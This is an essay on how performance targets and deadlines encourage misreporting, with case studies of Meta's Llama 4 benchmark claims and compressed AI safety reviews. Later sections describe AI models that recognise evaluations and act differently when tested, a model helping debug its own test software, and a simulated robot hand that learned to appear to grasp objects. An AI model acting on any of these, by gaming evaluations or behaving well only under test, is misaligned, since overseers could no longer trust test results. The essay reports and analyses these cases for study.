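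Companies usually set one target after another. In *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, Welsh and Ordóñez (2014) gave students five rounds of problems and paid them $1 for each goal they met. Four groups had goals that stayed high, stayed low, rose or fell, and a fifth group only had to do its best. Students whose goals stayed high or fell falsified their scores significantly more than the rest, according to *The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals*, a summary by the Notre Dame Deloitte Center for Ethical Leadership. Welsh and Ordóñez think that constant effort wears down people's self-control. People with high goals also miss more of them and so have more occasions to lie, which may explain part of the result.

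In *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment, using 101 people who were given goals that stayed high, given goals that kept rising, or told to do their best. The goals did not have the expected effect on honesty, although people whose goals kept rising considered them less fair and felt less committed to them. With about 34 people in each group, the study had a less than even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the word game, so its result is only mild evidence against such an effect.

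The stated purpose of a goal also seems to affect how much people cheat. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, compared outcome goals, which focus on the result and the reward, with learning goals, which focus on getting better at the task. In some of their studies, everyone had the same numerical target and the researchers changed only the reason they gave for it. Participants cheated substantially less and performed just as well when the researchers said they cared about learning rather than the final result, as the team explained in Science Trends' *How To Motivate Employee Performance Without Motivating Unethicality*. Making the goal harder increased cheating among people with outcome goals but not among people with learning goals.

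Attempts to reproduce a related result have been less encouraging. Daumiller and Janke (2019) found more cheating only when students were trying to look competent and the evaluation considered only results. *The Effect of Performance Goals and Evaluation Standard on Cheating* (Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested this again with 238 students in a laboratory and 253 online. The researchers urged half the students to make a very good impression and offered them up to €5 for doing well. Separately, they told half the students that only their answers counted and the other half that their reasoning mattered most. One measure of lying was whether a student claimed to have solved an anagram that had no solution.

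The push to look competent multiplied the odds of that lie by 1.36 in the laboratory and 1.02 online, where 1 would mean no effect. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.80 to 2.31 and 0.62 to 1.67, so both results are compatible with no effect. The online test was also weak, because the push barely changed how much students said they wanted to look competent. Judging students by results alone multiplied the odds of the lie by 1.78 in the laboratory and 0.99 online. But it roughly doubled the odds that an online student would correctly answer a general-knowledge question too hard for most people. A correct answer suggested that the student had looked it up.

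Overall, 38% of the laboratory group and 49% of the online group claimed to have solved an impossible anagram. Many students lied without any pressure to do so, so removing a target would not make everyone honest.

The largest body of evidence concerns students' attitudes rather than targets set for them. In *Academic cheating, achievement orientations, and culture values*, a meta-analysis of 80 studies from 27 countries, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined how cheating relates to students' wish to perform well or to learn. One of the correlations was −0.16, which would account for less than 3% of the variation in cheating. The relationships also varied with countries' cultural values. The small correlation is a reason to expect modest effects from motivation alone, though a student's general attitude is a poor proxy for a quota with a bonus attached.

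### What a deadline adds

A deadline can make an otherwise reasonable target infeasible, and it can also force people to decide in a hurry what to report. In the word game, the one-minute limit made students more likely to miss the goal, but they then had plenty of time to fill in the answer sheet. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some people who run out of time to do the work will misreport what they finished, but it doesn't show whether having to answer quickly makes people more or less honest.

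Schweitzer and colleagues advised managers to be especially vigilant when employees are close to a goal or a deadline. Their results directly support the advice about goals. Extending it to deadlines is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one when missing the date counts as failure.

Deadlines may also do damage even when nobody lies. If a manager sets the date and the number of tasks but not how thorough the work should be, thoroughness is the easiest thing to give up. The stock-picking experiment and the story of the Pinto both suggest this.

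### A tester with 92 checks out of 100

Suppose a tester has to finish 100 safety checks by Friday. By Friday afternoon she has done 92 and has no time for the other eight. Under a fixed quota, she gets 100 points for reporting 100 checks and nothing for reporting fewer. An honest report would earn her nothing, so she gains 100 points by inventing eight checks, or 12.5 points for each one.

Now suppose her manager tells her to report however many checks she has done and gives her a point for each. An honest report earns her 92 points, and inventing the last eight checks would add only eight more.

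If the tester loses 200 points when caught, lying under the quota raises her score on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below 50% (100 divided by 200). Under the other instruction, the chance must be below 4% (8 divided by 200). With a reliable audit of one report in ten, lying would therefore lower her average score under the other instruction, but she would still gain an average of 80 points by lying under the quota.

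This arithmetic leaves out conscience, which restrains many people, and how close the tester is to the target. A tester who had done only 40 checks would gain the same 100 points under the quota, but she would have to invent 60 checks, and the word game suggests that fewer people would do that. Students who were one word short of the paid goal overstated their results 48% of the time, compared with 15% for students who made eight words with no goal. If those rates applied to 100 testers who were eight checks short, they would file about 48 false reports under the quota and 15 without it. Nobody has shown that the rates would apply to real testers, who might be far more careful than students playing a word game.

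A false report also deprives other people of information. If two of the 100 checks would have revealed a fault, and the tester did the checks in random order, there is about a 15% chance that the eight she skipped include at least one of those two. The chance is higher if she left the hardest checks until last. An honest report of 92 checks would let the person in charge decide whether to wait until Monday.

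The tester could also rush through the last eight checks in a few minutes and tick them off. She could then truthfully say that she had done 100. A colleague reading the report would find the rushed checks harder to notice than eight missing results.

### Well-paid teams and colleagues who check

The percentages from these experiments are not a reliable guide to how many professionals will cheat. The students risked almost nothing, their lies did little harm, and the researchers took care to make them feel anonymous. A well-paid employee may gain much more than $2 from a false report, but she could also lose her job and her reputation. Higher pay increased cheating in Chao and Larkin's experiment, which is a reason not to assume that good salaries solve the problem, but the experiment did not test how people behave when their careers are at risk.

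The pattern does not seem to be limited to students. Welsh and colleagues also studied employees and found the same difference between outcome and learning goals. However, the employees already had their goals before the study, so other differences between their jobs may have contributed. *Motivated to disengage*, which reports three field and laboratory studies, links high goals to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual moral standards do not apply.

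The risk of a false report grows with the size of the team. If each of ten testers has an independent 5% chance of filing one, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%.

Review by colleagues is probably the most important difference from the word game. Schweitzer and colleagues thought that goals might not significantly increase dishonesty where other people can see the work and hold its author responsible. A colleague who tries to rerun the eight missing checks will find that nobody did them. But she needs time and access to do this, and she must be willing to report what she finds. If she has the same deadline, an honest review will make her miss it too, and she may let the report through, as Volkswagen's supervisors did with the defeat device.

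## Capability targets and the Llama 4 benchmark results

Students in the word game had an exact target of nine words in a minute. Capability targets at AI labs are often vaguer, and most are private. Outsiders learn about them mainly from executives' public statements, investor calls and leaks to journalists.

### What the targets look like

A capability target is often a benchmark score or a place on a leaderboard. In early 2025 the most influential leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, where LMArena ranked models by visitors' votes on pairs of replies. First place could change within days. In November 2024, Google took it on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th, and Google again on the 21st.

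Leaders also set targets by comparison with rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors on the company's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025) that Meta had wanted Llama 3 to be competitive with models whose weights are private, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might totally fail, which left staff some room to miss the dates, at least in public.

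Coming first is a harder target to plan for than a fixed score. Every lab can reach a score of 80%, but only one can be first, and rivals keep releasing new models, so staff can do everything they planned and still miss the target.

Chief executives set the public targets, and large sums depend on them. Meta spent $72 billion on capital investment in 2025 and forecast up to $135 billion for 2026, largely because of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Little is known about how these targets become goals for particular teams. Labs seldom disclose how they divide computing power between teams or whether bonuses depend on benchmark scores. Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but that doesn't show their pay depended on a capability target. There is better evidence that a team's survival can depend on its model, and much of it comes from Llama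 4.

### The release of Llama 4

Llama is a family of models whose weights Meta published for anyone to download. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Llama 4 was making great progress. He also said he kept telling his teams the year would be intense because they had about 48 weeks to get onto the trajectory he wanted.

By early April, Meta had pushed back the release at least twice, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. One reason was that the model had done worse on benchmarks than Meta had hoped, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Meta also worried that the model was worse than OpenAI's at spoken conversation.

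Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it in second place, but the Maverick that people could download was a different version.

Within days, developers noticed that Meta had promoted Llama 4 with results from an experimental version it had not released. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the results "fake" in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat and objected to Meta basing its marketing on an unreleased model. He thought the experimental version was juvenile and the released one "quite smart".

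LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. The experimental version gave long, heavily formatted replies with a lot of emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena corrected for style, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth. LMArena also tested the released version, which came 32nd.

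The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. The model Meta released was respectable but not leading. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Another combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, put Maverick ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Maverick did far worse on long texts, scoring 28.1% on a test of how well models understood long stories, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

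Scores can also change for innocent reasons. Artificial Analysis at first marked some multiple-choice answers wrong because of how the models phrased them. Once it accepted the phrase "The best answer is A", Scout's score rose from 36 to 43. A lab that complains about a disappointing score may therefore be right, and that gives it a defensible reason to keep looking for settings that raise the score.

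### What Meta denied and what it admitted

Just after Llama 4's release, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Meta's generative AI team posted on a Chinese-language forum that its leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into post-training to meet their targets. This would be like giving students the exam paper in advance. The post, quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, also mentioned an end-of-April deadline, after which Meta might stop investing.

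Nobody has verified the post, and one detail looks doubtful. The writer had heard that Meta's vice president of AI had resigned over the same practice. The writer probably meant Joelle Pineau, a research executive who had announced her departure the week before. But Pineau had thanked her managers warmly, and she promoted Llama 4 on the weekend of its release. If true, the post would be evidence of an infeasible target, a penalty and a shortcut, but it is too weak a source to establish any of them.

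Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the team, denied that it had trained the model on test questions, calling the claim "simply not true" and adding that "we would never do that". He said people were seeing uneven quality because other services had not yet set the models up properly. His denial did not cover the special version on LMArena, which Meta openly acknowledged. An article by The Verge, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quoted a spokesperson as saying "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and reported that LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta had done. In a statement that Willison also quoted, LMArena said that it had changed its policies and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters.

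Yann LeCun, who had just left as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, which suggests the practice was not limited to LMArena.

LeCun was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he was neither a close nor a neutral witness. He had recently said that he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama. He also left on bad terms and founded a company based on a rival approach. Landymore reports in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* that LeCun blamed Llama 4's failure on Zuckerberg's pressure to speed up. But in the quoted remarks, LeCun complains that the developers chose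 safe, proven ideas and does not mention pressure to fake results.

Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta "later admitted" using several unreleased versions, each tuned for particular tasks, to raise its scores. In its April 2025 statements, Meta acknowledged only the chat version. It is well established that Meta advertised a score from a model it had not released, but the claim that it did the same on other benchmarks depends mostly on LeCun's account. There is no good evidence that Meta trained on test questions.

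### Choosing the best of many versions

Meta had tested far more versions on LMArena than the one it advertised. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes and found that LMArena let some companies test unnamed variants in private and publish only the results they liked. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, making 43 in total.

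Testing many variants raises the expected top score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which people voted and what they asked. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 20 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

A difference of about 20 points can move a model several places in the LMArena ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper gives inconsistent simulation results for the gain from testing more variants. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in one place and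 about 50 points from twenty in another.

LMArena called this account misleading. It said it published a score only for the model a company released, so nobody could simply report their highest test result, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. If LMArena collects new votes after the release, that should remove most of the luck from the score. But the company can still choose the variant voters like best, which may not be the most useful one. The safeguard also failed with Llama 4, because Meta advertised the score of a version it had not released.

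A lab can also train on the kind of questions that Arena visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Companies with many models on the leaderboard collect far more Arena data than others. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

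Several of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which competes with these labs and submits its own models to the leaderboard. They disclose this, and it does not change the number of variants they counted. A more important limitation is that the count cannot show why Meta made 27 variants, since choosing among several versions is an ordinary part of development. Singh and colleagues also could not see the variants' private scores.

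### Llama 4 and the five conditions

Meta's staff did not reach the goal Zuckerberg had set, and the delays suggest they could not have reached it by April. That is fairly good evidence that the target was infeasible. However, Meta had already moved the date more than once, and it could have done so again or released the same model and advertised its true rank.

There is much less evidence that staff expected a penalty for saying the model was behind. Someone must have told the leaders about the weak results in reasoning and mathematics, since those results were one reason for the delays. The anonymous post contains the only account of a threat made in advance. Meta later broke up the team, but that could have affected what staff reported earlier only if they had expected it.

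The shortcut is the clearest part of the Llama 4 case. A team could build a version of its model that the benchmark's voters liked, test it alongside many others and advertise its score. Nobody had to invent a result, and no rule clearly prohibited this, so it was easier to justify than forging a signature at Wells Fargo, and perhaps more tempting to people who think of themselves as honest.

Before the release, outsiders had little chance of detecting that the model on LMArena differed from the one Meta would publish, because voters could not tell which model they were judging and the public could not see the private tests. Once Meta had published the weights, anyone could run the model and compare its answers with those on LMArena, and the mismatch came out within days. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, had been on sale for years before anyone tested them on the road with portable equipment.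 A lab that keeps its weights private would be harder to check, although outsiders could still test the version it sells.

Meta disclosed the special version in its announcement, but readers could easily have missed the disclosure, and Meta did not explain how much that version differed from the released one. This was misleading, but much less serious than Volkswagen telling regulators false stories for more than a year. Meta concealed more than it disclosed if LeCun is right about the other benchmarks.

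### How close this comes to a defeat device

In both cases a company tuned a product for a test, and customers got something that performed differently. The results from a Volkswagen in test mode and from the chat version of Maverick were real, but they did not predict how the car would perform on the road or how the downloaded model would perform.

Volkswagen sold the same car that regulators tested, with software that switched modes during tests. Meta instead sent LMArena one model and released another, like a carmaker preparing a special car for the test track. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues mention a closer precedent in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025): some smartphones boost their performance when their software detects a common benchmark.

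Meta also broke no legal limit. It could have released Llama 4 even with a low rank on LMArena, so it needed a high score for publicity, not for permission to sell. Developers who trusted the score may have wasted time and money on the wrong model, whereas Volkswagen's cars released harmful gases that people breathed whether or not they had bought one.

The Llama 4 benchmark result is closer to Wells Fargo's cross-sell metric than to an emissions test, because both companies used the numbers to impress outsiders. It is good evidence that a leading lab under pressure to show progress will present a flattering number. It does not show that the same lab would falsify a test for dangerous capabilities, where a wrong result would have more serious consequences and staff may have stronger scruples.

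### What punishing the team teaches

LeCun said that Zuckerberg "was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved." According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, and many people left.

Other reports support the outcome but suggest a different motive. According to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team's performance and blamed the team for the lack of progress on Behemoth. Later that month Meta split the AI group into a product team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took over the Llama models. *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (Axios, 2025) reported that nobody lost a job at that point. In June Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company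 that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In August 2025 Meta dissolved AGI Foundations and moved its staff to product, infrastructure and research groups. A leaked memo did not list the new team building Meta's largest models among the groups receiving staff, as Glover (2025) noted in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* The company also reportedly abandoned Behemoth. Meta moved Al-Dahle to other projects under Wang, according to Capital Brief, and he left to become Airbnb's chief technology officer in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Airbnb Hires Meta's Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief*, 2026).

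We can't tell from this how much of the punishment was for the misleading score and how much was for the disappointing model. Meta might well have reorganised after an honest failure too. If the next team that falls behind expects to be broken up whether it reports a weak result or is caught disguising one, cheating carries no extra penalty and is its only chance of survival. Leaders can make honesty the safer choice only by treating an honest failure noticeably better than a disguised one.

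Punishing a whole team also affects people who had no part in the misleading score. This could encourage colleagues to stop someone from cheating, but it could also encourage them to keep quiet once the cheating has happened, since they would lose their places on the team if they exposed it.

Meta's later behaviour is mildly encouraging. In January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that he expected the new organisation's first models to be good, but that it was more important for them to show how fast Meta was improving. That goal is easier to meet honestly than a goal of leading the field. When Meta released the first of these models, Muse Spark, in April, it published several results worse than its rivals' and acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks. On one set of difficult science questions, the model scored 89.5%, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Staff could evidently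 deliver some bad news, but the organisation was largely new, so this is weak evidence of what the old team had learned.

### Models that recognise tests

Researchers often make a different comparison with Volkswagen, in which the model itself behaves differently during a test. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced model might recognise an evaluation, behave well until it ends, and then act differently in use, as Volkswagen's cars did. Muse Spark has shown part of this pattern. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta found early evidence that this recognition might change the model's behaviour in a small number of safety tests, but decided that this was no reason to hold back the release.

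This is a serious problem for testing, but it is no evidence about pressure on staff. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately because they could not meet a target, whereas a model can learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues describe, people trained a simulated robotic hand by judging whether it had grasped an object, and it learned to appear to grasp the object without doing so. A lab with no deadlines and patient leaders could still end up with such a model. Pressure might affect whether staff investigate the behaviour, report it or delay a release because of it, but evidence for that would have to come from what the staff did.

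## Launch deadlines and shortened safety reviews

A safety review comes near the end of a model's development, so it is especially likely to be cut short when the launch date is fixed. If training finishes three weeks late and the launch date does not move, the reviewers lose three weeks, even if nobody has decided that safety matters less. A shortened review could have worse consequences than the Llama 4 score, because a lab's leaders rely on the review to decide whether to release the model.

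The evidence about these reviews varies in reliability. A lab's own admission that it rushed is the most reliable kind, because companies have little reason to exaggerate their faults. Witnesses under oath can be cross-examined and risk prosecution if they lie, but many have a stake in the case. Former employees who give their names risk their reputations, but some left unhappy and some never saw the review in question. Anonymous sources often know the most, because they may have run the tests themselves, but readers cannot judge their identities or motives.

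### GPT-4o's one-week review

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The *Post* relied on three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

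A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously on the company's behalf, confirmed that the evaluations had taken one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The company and the critics therefore agree on how long the tests took but disagree about whether the haste made them worse, though even the critics had expected the model to pass.

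The team had also prepared for the short window. In April the representative and the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if anything alarming came up in the tests, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results and advise the leaders.

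The fallback plan is an important difference from Volkswagen, whose supervisors believed they had no legal version of the engine that enough Americans would buy. OpenAI could have kept its launch date by releasing an older version of the model, so a tester could have reported a problem without delaying the launch. This assumes that OpenAI's leaders would have used the fallback, which they apparently never had to do.

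OpenAI also spent much longer than a week on other tests of GPT-4o. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, had access to successive versions from early March to late June. Ten worked on the earliest versions, 30 on the next, and 65 in each of the last two phases.

Held said OpenAI had left some multimedia features out of the launch to continue its safety work, much of which concerned speech. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the voice of the person talking to it, so OpenAI limited it to preset voices and added software that cuts off any other voice. OpenAI used the delay to make these features safer, but it published the system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch, so people who started using GPT-4o in May could not yet read the results.

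Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been referring to earlier work. His account suggests that OpenAI had rushed safety work before May, but it is not evidence of what happened during the week of the GPT-4o tests.

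The representative said the preparedness team concluded afterwards that it should not work this way again. Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

### Days to test o3

In April 2025, less than a year after the GPT-4o launch, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now allowed very little time for testing. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days with o3, a new model designed to reason at length before answering, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that they lacked resources and that the tests were less thorough, and they blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the approach "reckless".

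OpenAI was also criticised for what it tested. It had committed to checking for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialised data, such as biology data, to see how dangerous a skilled, patient person could make them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. If so, OpenAI had made its review narrower as well as faster. Deadlines may not have been the main reason, because these tests are expensive and need custom data and outside experts.

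A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, or intermediate versions of a model, and then kept changing the model before release.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the short window, saying the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated testing had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It also said that no standard required tests involving fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

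The claim about o3 rests mainly on anonymous testers. City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that labs were "all in a rush" and that no law required them to tell the public what their models could do. He had left OpenAI about a year earlier, so he could not describe the o3 tests firsthand. Still, if the testers are right, OpenAI soon broke its promise of more time.

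### A model that helped debug its own tests

The strongest evidence of time pressure comes from a voluntary disclosure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February. In Section 1.2.4.4, "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic reports that its staff relied heavily on the model while evaluating it. They used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to debug the software that ran its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems, all "under time pressure".

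This would be dangerous if the model had hidden aims. It could change how a test scored its answers, and the people in charge would then see a reassuring result that the model had helped produce. A model without hidden aims could also cause problems by introducing an ordinary programming error, which a tired reviewer might approve without understanding it.

Anthropic considers the risk insignificant for Opus 4.6 because it believes that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to develop dangerous hidden goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is less reassuring because the finding presumably rests partly on results from the same software that the model had helped repair. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested Opus 4.6, which provides some protection to the extent that they used their own software.

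Anthropic also warns that as models improve and development schedules stay compressed, staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It does not say that this happened with Opus 4.6. The section does not include how many days the staff had, what date they were working towards, or whether they dropped any tests.

Anthropic found some mistakes only after the launch. It improved its method for detecting when the model had reached an answer by unintended means, such as finding a leaked solution online, and then corrected several published scores, none by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. These scores measured general ability, so the errors did little harm. If a test for dangerous capabilities had needed a similar correction, customers would already have had the model.

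Unlike Volkswagen, Anthropic publicly disclosed a weakness in its own testing that outsiders would have struggled to discover. This disclosure about Opus 4.6 is good evidence that schedules put pressure on safety work at a lab known for caution, and also evidence that the lab was not hiding the problem.

### Testing windows from 2023 to 2026

By July 2026, some outside testers of several labs' models said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Their access was often poor too, as several testing organisations might share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage cap.

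| Model | Release or report | Testing window | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | The Decoder | Press report |
| GPT-4o, tests under the Preparedness Framework | May 2024 | One week | Sun Journal | Three anonymous insiders; an anonymous company representative confirmed the length |
| GPT-4o, outside red teaming | May 2024 | Early March to late June 2024 | OpenAI | Lab's own document |
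| o3 | April 2025 | Days | The Decoder | Anonymous testers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No figure, but "under time pressure" | Anthropic | Lab's own document |
| Recent models, not named | July 2026 | In some cases days instead of weeks | Axios | Testers, not named |

All the specific figures for short testing windows come from anonymous sources. The labs' own documents support the claim of time pressure at Anthropic but do not confirm that testers had only days.

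The figures also measure different things. GPT-4's six months seems to cover safety testing in general, while GPT-4o's week covers one set of tests. Red teaming of GPT-4o began about ten weeks before launch, so comparing six months with ten weeks would be fairer. That is still a large reduction, but much smaller than a fall from six months to one week. The o3 figure may cover only the period when testers had a nearly finished model.

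Outside testers may have lost time even where a lab's own staff did not. Axios also quotes Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, who attributes the short testing windows to labs giving access voluntarily, which leaves testers dependent on the labs' goodwill.

### What witnesses said under oath

Witnesses testified under oath about OpenAI's launches at a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a rival lab, xAI, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying the company's charitable purpose. His lawyers cited the company's safety record as evidence.

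The most specific testimony was about a review that Altman allegedly tried to avoid. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group, examined new models before release. Murati, who had left the company by then, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass this board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a copy of The Verge's report on techyes.pages.dev (2026).

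Tasha McCauley, a member of the board that fired Altman in November 2023, gave a similar account and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that the lawyers saw no need for a safety review before the model launched in India. McCauley may have learned of this from Murati or other executives, in which case her testimony adds little independent support.

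The mention of India may also combine two incidents. Musk's lawyer separately raised complaints that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had tested a version of GPT-4 before it went through OpenAI's safety review. If that happened, a partner skipped the review, which is different from OpenAI's own staff running out of time to finish it.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, said the company gradually shifted its focus from research to products and eventually dissolved both of its teams working on the long-term risks of AI. About half of her team left rather than take other jobs at the company. Asked under cross-examination about the enormous computing power that AI development requires, she accepted that commercial products needed it but thought it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra.

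Some of Campbell's testimony helped OpenAI. She thought xAI probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She had also signed the 2023 staff letter calling for Altman's return, because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a law professor at Columbia, who said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was applying non-profit governance standards to facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so his opinion is not evidence that those facts were true. John Coates of Harvard, an expert for OpenAI, disputed Schizer's testimony at length, though mainly on the company's financial dealings.

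Other witnesses disputed that OpenAI neglected safety. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, J. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after the launches of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so his experience as a director does not cover how OpenAI handled them.

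Joshua Achiam, who had worked at OpenAI since 2017, said the company was deeply committed to safety. Cross-examination revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and attributed the conflict to misunderstandings.

The court did not rule on the safety allegations. An advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Murati's testimony remains the best evidence for the GPT-4 Turbo incident because she took part in the conversation she described. But she had worked closely with Altman and complained in the same deposition that he had undermined her.

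### Why a short window may be long enough

A week of testing in 2026 could involve as much work as six months in 2023. Software can put thousands of questions to a model and score the answers overnight, which would once have taken people weeks. A larger team also needs less time, since 200 people put in as many hours in one week as 20 people do in ten, though the larger team will lose some of those hours to coordination.

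Labs can also start safety testing before the model is finished. Anthropic tested many versions of Opus 4.6 during training, including some without the usual safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Some versions did better on biology and others on hacking or independent work. Anthropic's final assessment combined scores from across these versions, so it could overstate the danger of the released version.

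If an early version of a model already shows a dangerous ability, the lab has months to prepare, which answers part of the objection to testing checkpoints. However, testing checkpoints works better for abilities than for behaviour. An early version's honesty is weak evidence of the final model's honesty if the training in between was meant to change it, so some tests have to wait for the finished version.

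A short review might also be enough when a lab releases a slightly better model every few months, because it can reuse most of its tests and concentrate on what has changed. But the lab has to test each model to find out how much it has changed, and can't assume from a short interval or a small change in the version number that a light review will do. Opus 4.6 came a little over two months after Opus 4.5, and the two scored almost the same on a set of real programming problems, 80.8% and 80.9%. Yet on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with hidden rules, the score rose from 37.6% to 68.8%. Anthropic also saw signs of hacking abilities that earlier models had lacked and that it had expected only later.

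More time before release would not prevent every kind of harm. The Hugging Face incident happened during safety testing, before any customer could use the models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do damage during training or internal tests, so outside testers should get access during training. If he is right, starting outside testing earlier would help more than adding two weeks just before launch.

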